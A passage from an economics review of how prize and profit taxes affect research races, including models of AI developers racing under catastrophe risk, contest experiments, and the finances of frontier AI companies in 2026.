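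He also lists several simplifications. Each lab chooses one research share for the whole period and cannot react if a rival pulls ahead. Safety effort is fixed, and the model omits income from customers during the race. Computing power grows at the same rate whatever the labs do, so a tax cannot slow the race by discouraging investment in new data centers.

### When to stop advancing

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked how far two firms would push a dangerous technology before stopping. Both firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. Better technology raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's. A catastrophe would permanently end both firms' profits, but it can happen only while at least one firm is advancing.

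For a firm that is level with its rival, going a little further is worthwhile only if

proportional gain in profit > catastrophe rate

Suppose a firm earns $10 billion a year, and one more step would raise this to $11 billion but carry an 8% risk of catastrophe. The expected payoff from taking the step is 0.92 × $11 billion, or about $10.1 billion a year, so the firm goes ahead. This calculation assumes the rival's technology stays fixed. If the rival keeps advancing too, the step is worth less than this.

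Fudenberg and Koh proved that neither firm goes beyond the point where the two rates are equal, provided that each sees immediately when the other stops. At that point, a firm advancing alone would have no reason to continue, so each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will stop too. The firms also never stop before the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced.

A proportional profits tax does not change the stopping point. If the tax rate is 50%, the same step raises after-tax profit from 5 to 5.5 billion, which is still a gain of 10%. A progressive tax can make the firm stop earlier. If the first 5 billion is exempt and the government takes half of the rest, the step raises after-tax profit from 7.5 to 8 billion. That gain of 6.7% is less than the 8% risk, so the firm stops.

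A fixed annual license fee would have the opposite effect. With a fee of 4 billion, the step would raise the firm's remaining profit from 6 to 7 billion, a gain of almost 17%. The fee makes the firm bolder because it leaves less profit to lose.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows how much a progressive tax could matter. If their unit of time is a year, the proportional gain from advancing is 80% a year for firms that are level, and the catastrophe rate starts at 20% a year and grows continuously at 40% a year. The firms stop after at most 3.5 years, and if they go that far, the chance of catastrophe by then is 78%. Suppose a tax is so progressive that a 1% increase in profit raises after-tax profit by only 0.5%. By the same formula, the firms would stop after at most 1.7 years, and if they went that far, the chance of catastrophe would be 39%.

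If the firms are too slow to learn that a rival has decided to stop, both may keep racing until a catastrophe happens. In another of the paper's examples, this can happen if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice. A proportional tax would not change that limit, but the same progressive tax would raise it to 35 years. The danger is greater still if each firm thinks its rival may be irrational and never stop, and with too little trust every equilibrium ends in catastrophe.

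The condition for stopping also changes if the technology remains dangerous after the firms stop developing it. Firms then compare the proportional gain in profit with

(growth of the catastrophe rate) / (discount rate + catastrophe rate)

A high but constant catastrophe rate does not stop the race in this case, because stopping would not reduce the danger. A higher rate can even prolong the race, since the firms have less of a future to protect. A proportional tax still has no effect, and a progressive tax still makes the firms stop sooner.

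*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) later allows firms to slow down, pause and resume. In the model, safety improves at a steady pace, and there is danger only while the most advanced technology is ahead of safety. Firms race when the danger is low, but can settle into advancing only as fast as safety does when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern is possible.

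Suppose the catastrophe rate is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety. Write g for the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, and G for the proportional growth in each firm's profits when both advance at top speed. Both firms are better off keeping pace with safety than racing forever if the catastrophe rate is above

(1 − g)G

If profits would grow by 20% a year and safety improves at half of the firms' top speed, firms would prefer restraint once the risk exceeded 10% a year. A proportional tax would not change this threshold, because after-tax profits would still grow by 20% a year. A progressive tax that halved that growth would lower the threshold to 5%, so firms would prefer restraint in less dangerous conditions too.

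### Deploying before a rival does

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considered the moment when either of two rivals could deploy a powerful AI system. Deploying it costs I. With probability q the system is safe and creates value V, of which the rival receives a share S. Otherwise each side suffers a loss of D. The payoffs are

First to deploy: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

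Follower: SqV − (1 − q)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. Each side wants to deploy first if V is greater than

I / ((1 − 2S)q)

Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, the system has an even chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each side $1 trillion. If the follower gets nothing, each side prefers to go first once the prize, V, exceeds $20 billion. But deployment has a positive expected payoff for the side that deploys only if V exceeds $1.02 trillion, and for the two sides together only if V exceeds $2.02 trillion. Tan calls the range between $20 billion and $1.02 trillion the "suicide region" because each side deploys even though it expects to lose.

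Sharing the prize raises the 20 billion threshold. The threshold is 40 billion if the follower receives a quarter of the value, and 100 billion if it receives 40%. Reaching the level that is best for both sides together would require giving the follower 49.5%. Tan suggests that a windfall clause could provide this share.

A prize tax also raises the threshold, because deployment costs money. If the follower gets nothing and the deployment cost is not deductible, the threshold becomes I/((1 − t)q). A 50% tax raises it to 40 billion, the same level as when the follower gets a quarter of the value. If the first to deploy could deduct the full cost, the tax would not affect the threshold.

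The tax has to be very high if the cost is small compared with the prize. For a system worth $300 billion, a side would stop trying to go first only if the tax rate were above 93%, or if the follower received about 47% of the value.

Tan also proposes private liability, backed by a deposit that the deploying side must set aside in advance. If that side would lose a $100 billion deposit when the system turned out to be unsafe, the threshold would rise from $20 billion to $120 billion. A prize tax would need a rate of 83% to do the same. The deposit works better because only the deploying side bears its cost. In practice, Tan would make the deposit depend on an independent safety certificate, since nobody could collect it after a large enough catastrophe.

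The loss from catastrophe cancels out only under the assumption that waiting makes no one safer, because if one side holds back, the other deploys an equally dangerous system. This assumption fits the last moments of a race better than its early years, when a firm that slows down might lead its rival to slow down too.

The result also changes if each side thinks its own system is safer. In the example, suppose one side believes its system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 49% chance. Going first then appears to reduce the expected loss from catastrophe by 10 billion, which equals the cost of deployment. That side would want to deploy first even without a prize, so taxing the prize would not stop it.

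### Choosing between speed and safety

In Tan's basic model, neither side can make its system safer at the moment of decision. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms instead divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety reduces the risk of disaster but slows the firm down, which lowers its chance of being first.

When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry devotes more of them to speed, and the risk of disaster rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though the expected value of success is negative. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a disaster would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

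Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but the effect on safety also depends on the number of firms. In a market with few firms, more resources can make the outcome safer, because firms spend part of the increase on safety. Above the critical number of firms, more resources increase the risk. A tax that left firms with less to spend during the race would therefore slow development, but could make a concentrated industry more dangerous. A tax that the winner pays afterwards avoids this problem, unless the smaller prize leads investors to provide less money.

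Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that other policies can help in some circumstances, including mergers, credible commitments to safety and a cautious public competitor. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that the answer "isn't always to tax or restrict resources". Limiting the number of firms and supporting those that remain might work better.

A smaller prize can still encourage firms to be careful if a catastrophe would destroy more than the prize. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the owners of the hurrying firm would also lose other property worth $30 billion in a catastrophe. A 10% risk of losing it is an expected loss of $3 billion. Without a tax, hurrying raises their expected winnings by $4 billion, so they hurry. A 50% tax on the prize reduces this gain to $2 billion but leaves the expected loss of their other property at $3 billion, so they choose to be careful.

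### What holds the firms back

The models differ mainly in what stops firms from going even faster or deploying even sooner. The table compares a flat tax on everything the firms receive, without deductions, to a policy aimed at the largest rewards.

| Model | What restrains the firms | Equal tax on everything | Policy aimed at the largest rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | A disaster would destroy the benefits of anyone's success | No effect | A tax on the winner increases safety if losers also benefit |
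| Bova and colleagues | The same | No effect | Donations increase safety if the firms value them |
| Gan | A catastrophe would destroy every lab's value | No effect | A prize tax slows the race if losers keep something |
| Fudenberg and Koh, both papers | A catastrophe would end future profits | No effect | A progressive tax encourages restraint |
| Tan | The cost of deployment | Raises the threshold | Sharing the prize raises the threshold |
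| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Limited resources and the losses from disaster | Depends on whether the tax covers everything at risk | Could increase safety if firms have other things to lose |

Tan's model is closest to an ordinary patent race in this respect. It includes the largest catastrophe, but the catastrophe does not restrain either side, so a prize tax can work only through the cost of deployment. In the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh, speed has no separate money cost, so a general profits tax would collect revenue without slowing the firms. A government that relied on the results for ordinary patent races would wrongly expect the tax to slow them.

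Real firms probably face both kinds of restraint, so the size of the money cost matters. In the opening example, hurrying raises a firm's expected winnings by $4 billion before tax. If hurrying also costs the firm $3 billion that it cannot deduct, any tax above 25% will make the firm careful. If it costs only $300 million, the tax has to be above 92.5%.

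## Evidence from experiments and from real research races

People in laboratory contests spend less when the prize is smaller, as the models predict, but they usually spend much more than predicted. If they overspend because they enjoy winning, a tax may reduce their spending by less than the models predict. In a lottery contest between two firms, a 50% prize tax would cut spending by 29% instead of 50% if the firms enjoyed winning enough to explain the typical overspending. Evidence from real research is less direct because it does not compare the same race with and without a tax.

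### Effort and the size of the prize

In a typical contest experiment, each participant chooses how much to spend trying to win a sum of money. The researchers set the prize and the rules, so they can compare spending with the equilibrium. With real firms, they would have to guess what winning is worth to each firm.

Sheremeta (2018) reviewed these studies in *Experimental Research on Contests* and found that most predictions about the direction of effects hold. Total effort rises with the prize, both in lottery contests and in tournaments that depend partly on luck. It also rises with the number of contestants, although each may put in less effort. Weaker contestants reduce their effort against stronger ones, and everyone puts in less when luck matters more.

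The experiments on prize size directly test the basic effect of a prize tax if people treat a taxed prize like a smaller untaxed one. They provide better evidence that a tax would reduce effort than of the size of the reduction.

*Appropriability and Market Structure in a Stochastic Invention Model* (Isaac and Reynolds, 1988) tested the random-discovery race in the laboratory. Larger groups did more research in total, as the models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde both predict for a fixed prize. The Nash equilibrium also predicted typical spending well, unlike in most lottery contests.

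Isaac and Reynolds also report that research spending was "inversely related" to appropriability, the extent to which an inventor captures the value of a discovery. Read literally, this means that people spent more when they could keep less, whereas a prize tax should make them spend less. The result is weak evidence for or against that prediction, however, because appropriability can also depend on what the losers receive, which a prize tax leaves unchanged.

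Weaker patents also shrink the prize, but they do not always reduce innovation in the laboratory. *Laboratory experiments in innovation research*, by Brüggemann and Bizer, describes a 2014 experiment by Joy Buchanan and Bart Wilson in which participants searched for new goods that could be sold many times. In one version, only the discoverer could sell a new good, and in the other, anyone could. The total value of the new goods was about the same in both. However, participants were building a small economy rather than racing for one discovery, and removing the discoverer's exclusive right also let them use each other's work.

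### What a taste for winning does to a tax

Across 30 lottery-contest experiments, Sheremeta found that average effort was 72% above equilibrium. Three equal contestants who overspent by that much would together spend about 115% of the prize. In some experiments, participants did lose money on average. Overspending is less consistent in all-pay auctions, where larger groups tend to overspend but pairs do not always do so.

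One explanation is that people value winning itself. To test this, Sheremeta had participants compete for a prize and then for no prize. Those who spent money just to be named the winner also spent more than the others when there was a prize.

Suppose that winning gives each of two firms a satisfaction worth w, which the government cannot tax. In a lottery contest, each firm then spends

[(1 − t)V + w] / 4

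With a prize of 100 million dollars, the standard prediction is that each firm spends 25 million. If each firm spends 72% more than that, or 43 million, the extra value of winning, w, must be 72 million. A 50% tax takes half of the prize but none of w, so each firm cuts its spending only to 30.5 million.

A tax has a different effect if people overspend because they want to do better than their rivals. Suppose each firm counts every dollar its rival earns as a loss of 72 cents. A prize of $100 million is then worth $172 million to each firm, because winning also keeps the prize from the rival. A tax reduces both parts of this value by the same proportion. The table compares the cases, with amounts in millions of dollars.

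| What the firms care about | Spending per firm, no tax | Spending per firm, 50% tax | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own profit | 25 | 12.5 | 50% |
| Their own profit and winning | 43 | 30.5 | 29% |
| Their own profit and their rival's | 43 | 21.5 | 50% |

The tax reduces spending by $12.5 million whether or not firms like to win. The percentage reduction is smaller for firms that like to win because they spend more to begin with. The government would need a tax of 86% to halve their spending.

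Sheremeta lists two more explanations, mistakes and impulsiveness. In a 2017 study, he measured impulsiveness with puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong and found that it might be one of the most important causes of overspending. If impulsive people choose their budgets without much thought for the prize, a tax on it would affect them less than the models predict.

Companies may behave differently from individuals. In the example with a taste for winning, each firm loses an average of 5.5 million in cash after the 50% tax, because it spends 30.5 million for an even chance at 50 million. Investors who care only about money would not support that for long, but a founder who has secure control of the company and strongly wants to be first might continue.

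### Deciding whether to enter

*Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) studied how the division of a prize affects who competes for it. In the experiment, 93 students at Purdue University added up sets of five two-digit numbers by hand for five minutes at a time. The first 24 contestants provided scores for later participants to compete against. The other 69 could choose between a contest and a safe payment of 40 cents per correct answer.

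Each contest had four contestants and a prize of $20. In one version the best performer won the whole prize, and in the other the four split it in proportion to their correct answers. Before choosing whether to enter, students saw how well their three opponents had done when paid per answer. The table shows how often students entered.

| Opponents | Winner takes all | Prize shared in proportion |
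|---|---|---|
| Weaker group | 91% | 93% |
| Stronger group | 25% | 43% |
| Group with one exceptional performer | 7% | 51% |
| All groups | 41% | 62% |

As predicted, winner-take-all prizes mainly discouraged weaker contestants. The shared prize attracted enough extra entrants to raise the number of problems solved in the contests by 40%. But the prize rule mostly changed whether people worked in the contests or for the safe payment. Their total output across both was almost the same under the two prizes (2,517 and 2,580 problems).

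The experiment did not tax the prize, but its payoffs can be used to calculate how a tax could affect entry. A student who expected to solve 12 problems could earn $4.80 safely, so a $20 prize was worth competing for if the chance of winning was above 24%. A 50% tax on the prize would have raised that threshold to 48%.

Students might not have responded so precisely. Cason and colleagues estimated that 36% of entries were mistakes, meaning that the student could have expected to earn more from the safe payment. Only 8.5% of decisions to stay out were mistakes. If firms are similarly overconfident, fewer would leave after a tax than the entry formulas predict.

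A desire to win for its own sake would have the same effect. In the earlier lottery contest with an entry cost of 1 million, a 75% tax reduced the number of firms from ten to five. If each firm also valued winning itself at 72 million, the same tax would reduce the number from thirteen to nine.

Students performed about equally well under both prize rules. This is weak evidence about research spending, because students who had already committed five minutes to arithmetic could do little to vary their effort. The experiment also does not test how many firms enter in equilibrium, because students competed against recorded scores, so one person's entry did not make the contest less attractive to anyone else.

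### Leaders and followers

Models of multi-stage races predict that the leader invests more than the follower, and that both invest most when the race is close. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, tested Harris and Vickers's version and found only limited support. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and the race did not turn into a near-monopoly as the gap widened. Tied competitors did invest more near the finish, but people generally invested more as they made progress, so this may have had little to do with rivalry.

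A newer experiment supports the theory more strongly. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 participants run 470 races in pairs. A player needed 16 units of knowledge to win a prize of 20. In each round, a player could gain one unit for 0.2, two units for 0.8, or none at no cost. If both players invested, each gained one extra unit by learning from the other.

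In equilibrium, players who are level always buy two units. A player who is two or more units behind gives up, and the leader continues with one unit per round. The table shows the average number of units participants actually bought per round.

| Position at the start of the round | Long races | Short races |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

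The order was as predicted, and players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. But followers gave up much less readily than predicted. In every race with an unequal start, the follower began at least two units behind and should have invested nothing. When players started level, they also wasted less money than predicted. All 94 of those races should have ended in a tie after an expensive contest, but only 50 of the 470 races overall ended in a tie.

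The different rules may explain why the two experiments disagree about leaders. Progress was partly random in Zizzo's race, so a follower could still hope to catch up by luck. In Kassab and Xie's race, the players knew exactly how much progress each investment would bring.

Neither experiment tests the prediction that a tax makes followers quit sooner. Kassab and Xie kept the prize at 20 throughout. In their longest race with a level start, the model predicts that each player will spend 4.8 over six rounds and receive half the prize, or 10. A 50% tax would lower that half to 5, which still covers the spending, so the predicted investments would not change. Above about 52%, a player's half would no longer cover the cost of competing at full speed. Repeating the experiment with a prize of 10, which is what a 50% tax would leave, would show whether people ignore such a tax.

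Competitors might react to a tax on the prize in ways the model leaves out. Kassab and Xie describe a 2010 experiment by Yves Breitmoser and colleagues on a long series of patent races. Participants responded less to changes in the game's rewards and costs than the standard equilibrium predicts. A model in which people choose better options more often, but not always, fitted their behavior well. If competitors in real races behave the same way, they would slow down gradually as the tax rises, rather than all at once at a particular rate.

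An experiment by Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2018) comes closer to varying the reward for progress. Pairs of participants invested in a series of innovations, and the researchers varied the strength of market competition between them. Stronger competition lowers the profits of firms that are level, so getting ahead is worth more and catching up is worth less. Kassab and Xie report that under stronger competition, participants who were level invested more and those who were behind invested less. Both groups responded to the size of their next reward in the direction the models predict.

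### Speed and safety in an idealized AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analyzed how 338 people, recruited online and assigned to pairs, chose between speed and safety. In each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. A race lasted nine rounds on average, and the player further ahead at the end won 100 points.

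Unsafe choices created a risk that a winner would lose everything earned in the task. The researchers varied only the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% for a player who always chose Unsafe. The prize was the same in every race, so the experiment does not show how a prize tax would affect safety.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that participants would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The finding in the paper's title comes from later, exploratory analysis.

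In that analysis, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. These players might have been imitating the rival or defending themselves, and the study cannot separate the effect of one move from the effects of everything that happened earlier in the race.

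The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction.

The payoffs help explain why people took the risk. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also stays Safe ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once, in the last round, wins the race but has a 10% risk of losing everything, for an expected 99 points. If a tax halved the prize, staying Safe would earn 34 points and choosing Unsafe once would earn an expected 54, so the Unsafe move would still have the higher expected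 payoff.

The tax has little effect because it also reduces what the player could lose, as in several models of catastrophe. But in those models one firm's carelessness can ruin everyone, whereas a player who chose Unsafe in the experiment risked only their own earnings. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a rival's speed, but not whether a shared danger would make them more careful.

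### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the prestige. The structures go into a public database with standard measures of their quality. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2025) used this database in *Race to the Bottom* to study whether more valuable targets lead to more intense racing.

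Hill and Stein's "Race to the Bottom" estimates how important each protein structure was likely to be before anyone had solved it. More promising structures attracted more competing teams, and the teams finished them faster but at lower quality. This pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that competition caused at least part of it, though important proteins might also be harder to study well.

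Hill and Stein's study is some of the best field evidence that a larger prize produces more entry and more haste. It supports the predicted effect of a tax only by analogy, because they compared different proteins rather than changing the reward for the same one. It also suggests that teams under less pressure might do better work, a possible benefit of a smaller prize that most patent-race models leave out.

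In a related paper, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein found that when two teams raced to the same structure, the losing team's paper still received about 45% of the two papers' combined citations. The standard assumption that losers get nothing is therefore far from true in this field. The scientists they surveyed overestimated the penalty for losing, which could make them race harder than the real rewards justify.

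With so small a gap between winner and loser, a prize tax would have an unusually large effect. If the winning company earned $55 million and the loser $45 million, a 10% tax on the winner would reduce the gap from $10 million to $4.5 million. Both companies would keep a strong stand-alone incentive to do research, but they would have much less reason to rush to finish first.

### Drug companies and their rivals

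In *Racing to Invest?* (1994), Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson looked for racing in drug discovery, using internal records from ten major pharmaceutical companies. Companies often increased spending in the same field at the same time, but largely because they were responding to the same scientific opportunities. After accounting for these shared opportunities, Cockburn and Henderson found only a weak relationship between one company's research spending and its rivals'. A company's research also tended to be more productive when its rivals were successful, which suggests that companies learned from one another.

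These results are evidence against the idea that every company matches its rivals' spending, but they do not rule out racing. In the models, faster rivals can lead a company to spend more or less, depending on when it pays for its research and whether it is ahead or behind. An average over many projects could therefore show little reaction even if individual companies responded strongly.

Patent records show many races in which both firms continued well into development, even though some models without uncertainty predict that one firm should drop out as soon as the other takes a small lead. But a firm that gives up early may never apply for a patent, so these records may leave out the races in which the prediction was correct.

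### Predictions that remain largely untested

Moving from laboratory results to policy requires caution. Brüggemann and Bizer note that critics object to the small stakes, the artificial setting and the reliance on students, and suggest that researchers or entrepreneurs might sometimes be better participants. They defend experiments because they can isolate one cause, which is very difficult with company data. They add that the experiments on research competition test theoretical models rather than particular policies.

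An experiment by Julia Brüggemann (2015) tested subsidies for innovation, one possible use of the tax revenue. Participants built and extended words in a game based on Scrabble, and some received subsidies for doing so. The subsidies replaced part of what participants would have invested themselves and did not increase innovation. The lottery contest model discussed earlier instead predicts that firms add a research subsidy to their own spending. The word game was not a winner-take-all race, so its results do not refute that prediction, but they are a reason to test it before relying on it.

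None of the studies described here varied whether firms could deduct their research costs, although this can determine whether a tax slows a race at all. Nor did they test whether a tax on the stronger firm alone speeds up a race. That argument depends on the discouragement effect, for which Sheremeta found good support in all-pay auctions. But a tax levels the contest by shrinking the stronger firm's prize, and that firm might respond by cutting its spending, which in theory it should not do.

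## How well the models fit frontier AI developers

No single economic model describes competition among frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Several of them earn large revenues from successive AI systems, and leads have been short, so their competition for customers resembles a series of races. But if AI systems took over AI research, one company might gain a lead that its rivals could never close. Competition would then be much closer to a race for a single prize, which a prize tax would affect differently.

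### An early model of the AI race

In *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (2020), Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri modeled the competition to build an AI that matches human intelligence on every kind of problem. They treated it as an all-pay contest, in which losers also bear their own costs, and recommended taxing AI. Unlike in an all-pay auction, the biggest spender does not always win. A team that spends x while its rivals spend y succeeds with probability

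a · x / (b + x + y)

Here a is the highest chance of success that the team's technology allows, and b measures how difficult the research is. Every team may fail.

The teams want to win rather than to make money, but they cannot spend more than they expect to earn. Each keeps adding to its budget until its expected profit is zero. The team with the best combination of technology and costs ends up spending

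(1 − t)aV − b

and the others stay out, because they would lose money against it.

Suppose V is $100 billion, a is 80% and b is $20 billion. Without a tax, the best team spends $60 billion and has a 60% chance of success. A 50% tax cuts its spending to $20 billion and its chance to 40%, and a 75% tax ends the research. If the team had no rivals and wanted profit instead, it would spend $20 billion without a tax and about $8 billion with a 50% tax.

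Naudé and Dimitri proposed a tax rate that depends on how dangerous the winning system is, from zero for the safest to 100% for the most dangerous. A government would need a reliable way to measure that danger.

They also expected few teams to compete, and pointed out that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning. The field is still small in 2026, but Google is the only one of those companies among today's three leaders. The other two leaders are Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

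### One winner

The assumption of a single winner does not fit today's market for AI products. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, according to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026). A company in second place can therefore still have revenue of tens of billions of dollars a year.

In *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and investor in Anthropic, estimated each developer's share of what businesses pay for direct access to language models. The table shows these estimates as reported by 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese news article on the study.

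| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| All others | 12% | 5% |

Pejic notes that such figures understate Google's position, because Google sells much of its AI to businesses as part of other products.

The leader has also changed. Investors long saw Anthropic as the underdog, but its valuation passed OpenAI's for the first time in May 2026, Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Usage has shifted even faster on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was the most used model there in the first week of December 2025. By the end of October 2026, Chinese companies had four of the top five models, according to 吕's *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国* (2026).

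Followers can also copy the leaders. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the leading closed ones. A company can narrow such a gap by distillation, training its own model on a stronger model's outputs.

A tax on the winner alone has a stronger effect when second place also pays well than when only the winner is rewarded. If the two companies' quarterly revenues are taken as the rewards for first and second place, the gap between them is $7 billion. A 20% tax on both companies would reduce the gap by 20%, to $5.6 billion, while a 20% tax on the leader alone would reduce it by almost half, to $3.6 billion. Under either tax, both companies would still have a strong reason to keep improving their models, because one that stopped would soon lose second place as well.

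Losing is also less costly for a company that does business with the winner. Google has agreed to supply Anthropic with about $114.5 billion of computing, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese article on Anthropic's filing to go public. Suppose Google would earn $100 billion from winning the race, or $20 billion from selling computing to Anthropic if Anthropic won. A 50% tax on only the prize would cut the difference between Google's earnings from winning and losing from $80 billion to $30 billion, or by more than 60%.

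A tax can slow research more when imitators copy discoveries. In the earlier example of repeated races, a 50% tax lengthened the wait for each discovery by only 44%, because it also slowed challengers and so let each leader keep its profits for longer. If imitators instead end the leader's profits after six months on average, whatever the tax rate, the leader gains little from slower challengers, and the tax lengthens the wait by about 90%.

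If labs could copy each other's findings completely and immediately, there would be no contest to tax. In Gan's model, labs that publish every finding at once slow down to the pace a common rule would set, because none of them can get ahead and each bears all the danger its research adds. In practice, open releases come some time after the findings, and labs keep some of their research private.

### A fixed finish line

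Customers buy successive AI models rather than waiting for a final one. In late 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2, Google Neon, and Amazon its first open model, Ergo, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo Ventures, said that the most capable models attract most business spending, but that new releases keep any lead from being permanent.

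Automated AI research could create something closer to a finish line. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. In his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

Gan's scenario suggests why a small lead might matter so much. In it, AI takes 18 months to surpass human scientists, but research speeds up so much along the way that, by his measure, AI is only halfway there after about 15 months. A lab with a three-month lead would therefore finish when its rival was halfway. Even so, in his model a lab that finishes three months before its only rival has just a 56% chance of the prize, because finishing first does not guarantee commercial leadership.

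A tax usually delays a discovery more in a single race than in repeated ones, so its effect on AI developers depends partly on whether their race has a finish line. It also depends on when the profits are taxed. A tax on the profits from this year's models would leave companies with less money to spend, but it would barely reduce the reward for automating research, since most of the profits from automation would come later. To weaken the incentive to automate research, a government would have to convince companies that it would still be able to tax the winner years from now.

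### Spending limited by expected profit

In the models, a firm spends no more than it expects to earn back from the prize. AI developers' current losses are consistent with this, because the payoff may come later. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter. Pejic puts this at 24 times Anthropic's loss, which implies that Anthropic lost a little less than $600 million.

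Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 makes its finances look worse than they are, because $72.4 billion of it came from accounting charges that used no cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). The company made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter. Its computing costs fell from 160% of revenue in 2025 to 48% in the first half of 2026.

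Both OpenAI and Anthropic can spend far more than they currently earn. Forlini reported that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year and has $130 billion, enough for almost three more years at the same rate. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its public offering, by Mowshowitz's count, and raised another $107 billion through the offering and a private placement. A tax that reduced expected profits would therefore not force either company to slow down immediately.

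A tax on the prize would matter when AI developers next needed to raise money. Forlini reported that OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion even after lowering its target valuation. Its annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, 20% below the company's own expectations. Investors evidently pay attention to future profits, which the tax would directly lower.

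A tax has less effect on companies that have already signed long contracts. Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments range from more than $530 billion in the Chinese summary of the filing to $895 billion in Parekh (2026), *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*. Parekh lists $750 billion for OpenAI.

In the lottery contest, two firms competing for a $100 billion prize each spend $25 billion. A 50% tax on the prize would normally cut each firm's spending to $12.5 billion. If each had already committed $20 billion that it could not recover, its spending would fall only to $20 billion, a reduction of 20% rather than 50%.

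Some commitments are more flexible. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, but either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to the investment site inter.capital. A company can also move computing from research to serving customers, so a tax might slow research even if the company kept every chip it had agreed to rent.

Menlo Ventures estimated that businesses will pay $1.70 to use AI this year for every dollar the industry spends on developing models. Developers' profit is less than the 70-cent difference because some of the revenue goes to other companies and running the models for customers is expensive.

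A tax on profit could also favor Google, which can deduct the cost of a failed AI project from its advertising profits straight away.

### Few barriers to entry

The assumption of free entry fits frontier AI poorly, because a newcomer would need enormous amounts of computing and its rivals have already reserved much of the supply. Anthropic's agreements include about $110 billion with Amazon and $45 billion with Microsoft, as well as its contract with Google. Menlo estimates that the share of business AI spending going to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rose from 50% to 69% in a year.

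Entry is easier a little behind the frontier, as Amazon's Ergo and the Chinese open-weight models show. But less capable models earn much less. Between September 2025 and September 2026, open models' share of American companies' usage rose from 11% to 19%, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Menlo measured usage in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. A million tokens cost an average of 13 cents on open models and 70 cents on closed ones.

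With this few firms, a tax that drives out even one of them has a large effect. Suppose a lottery contest has a prize worth $1 trillion and costs $100 billion to enter. Three firms enter, and their total research spending is $667 billion. With a 50% tax, only two enter, and their total research spending falls to $250 billion. If the tax is above 60%, only one firm enters, and it has no rival to race against.

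These figures apply to a tax that companies know about before they enter. If all three had already paid the $100 billion, none would leave because of a 50% tax, and total spending would fall only to $333 billion. A prize tax introduced today would therefore probably do more to protect the existing leaders from new competitors than to reduce their number.

Fewer competitors could make development safer, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. But if the best-financed firm is also the least careful, a tax that removes its rivals could increase the danger.

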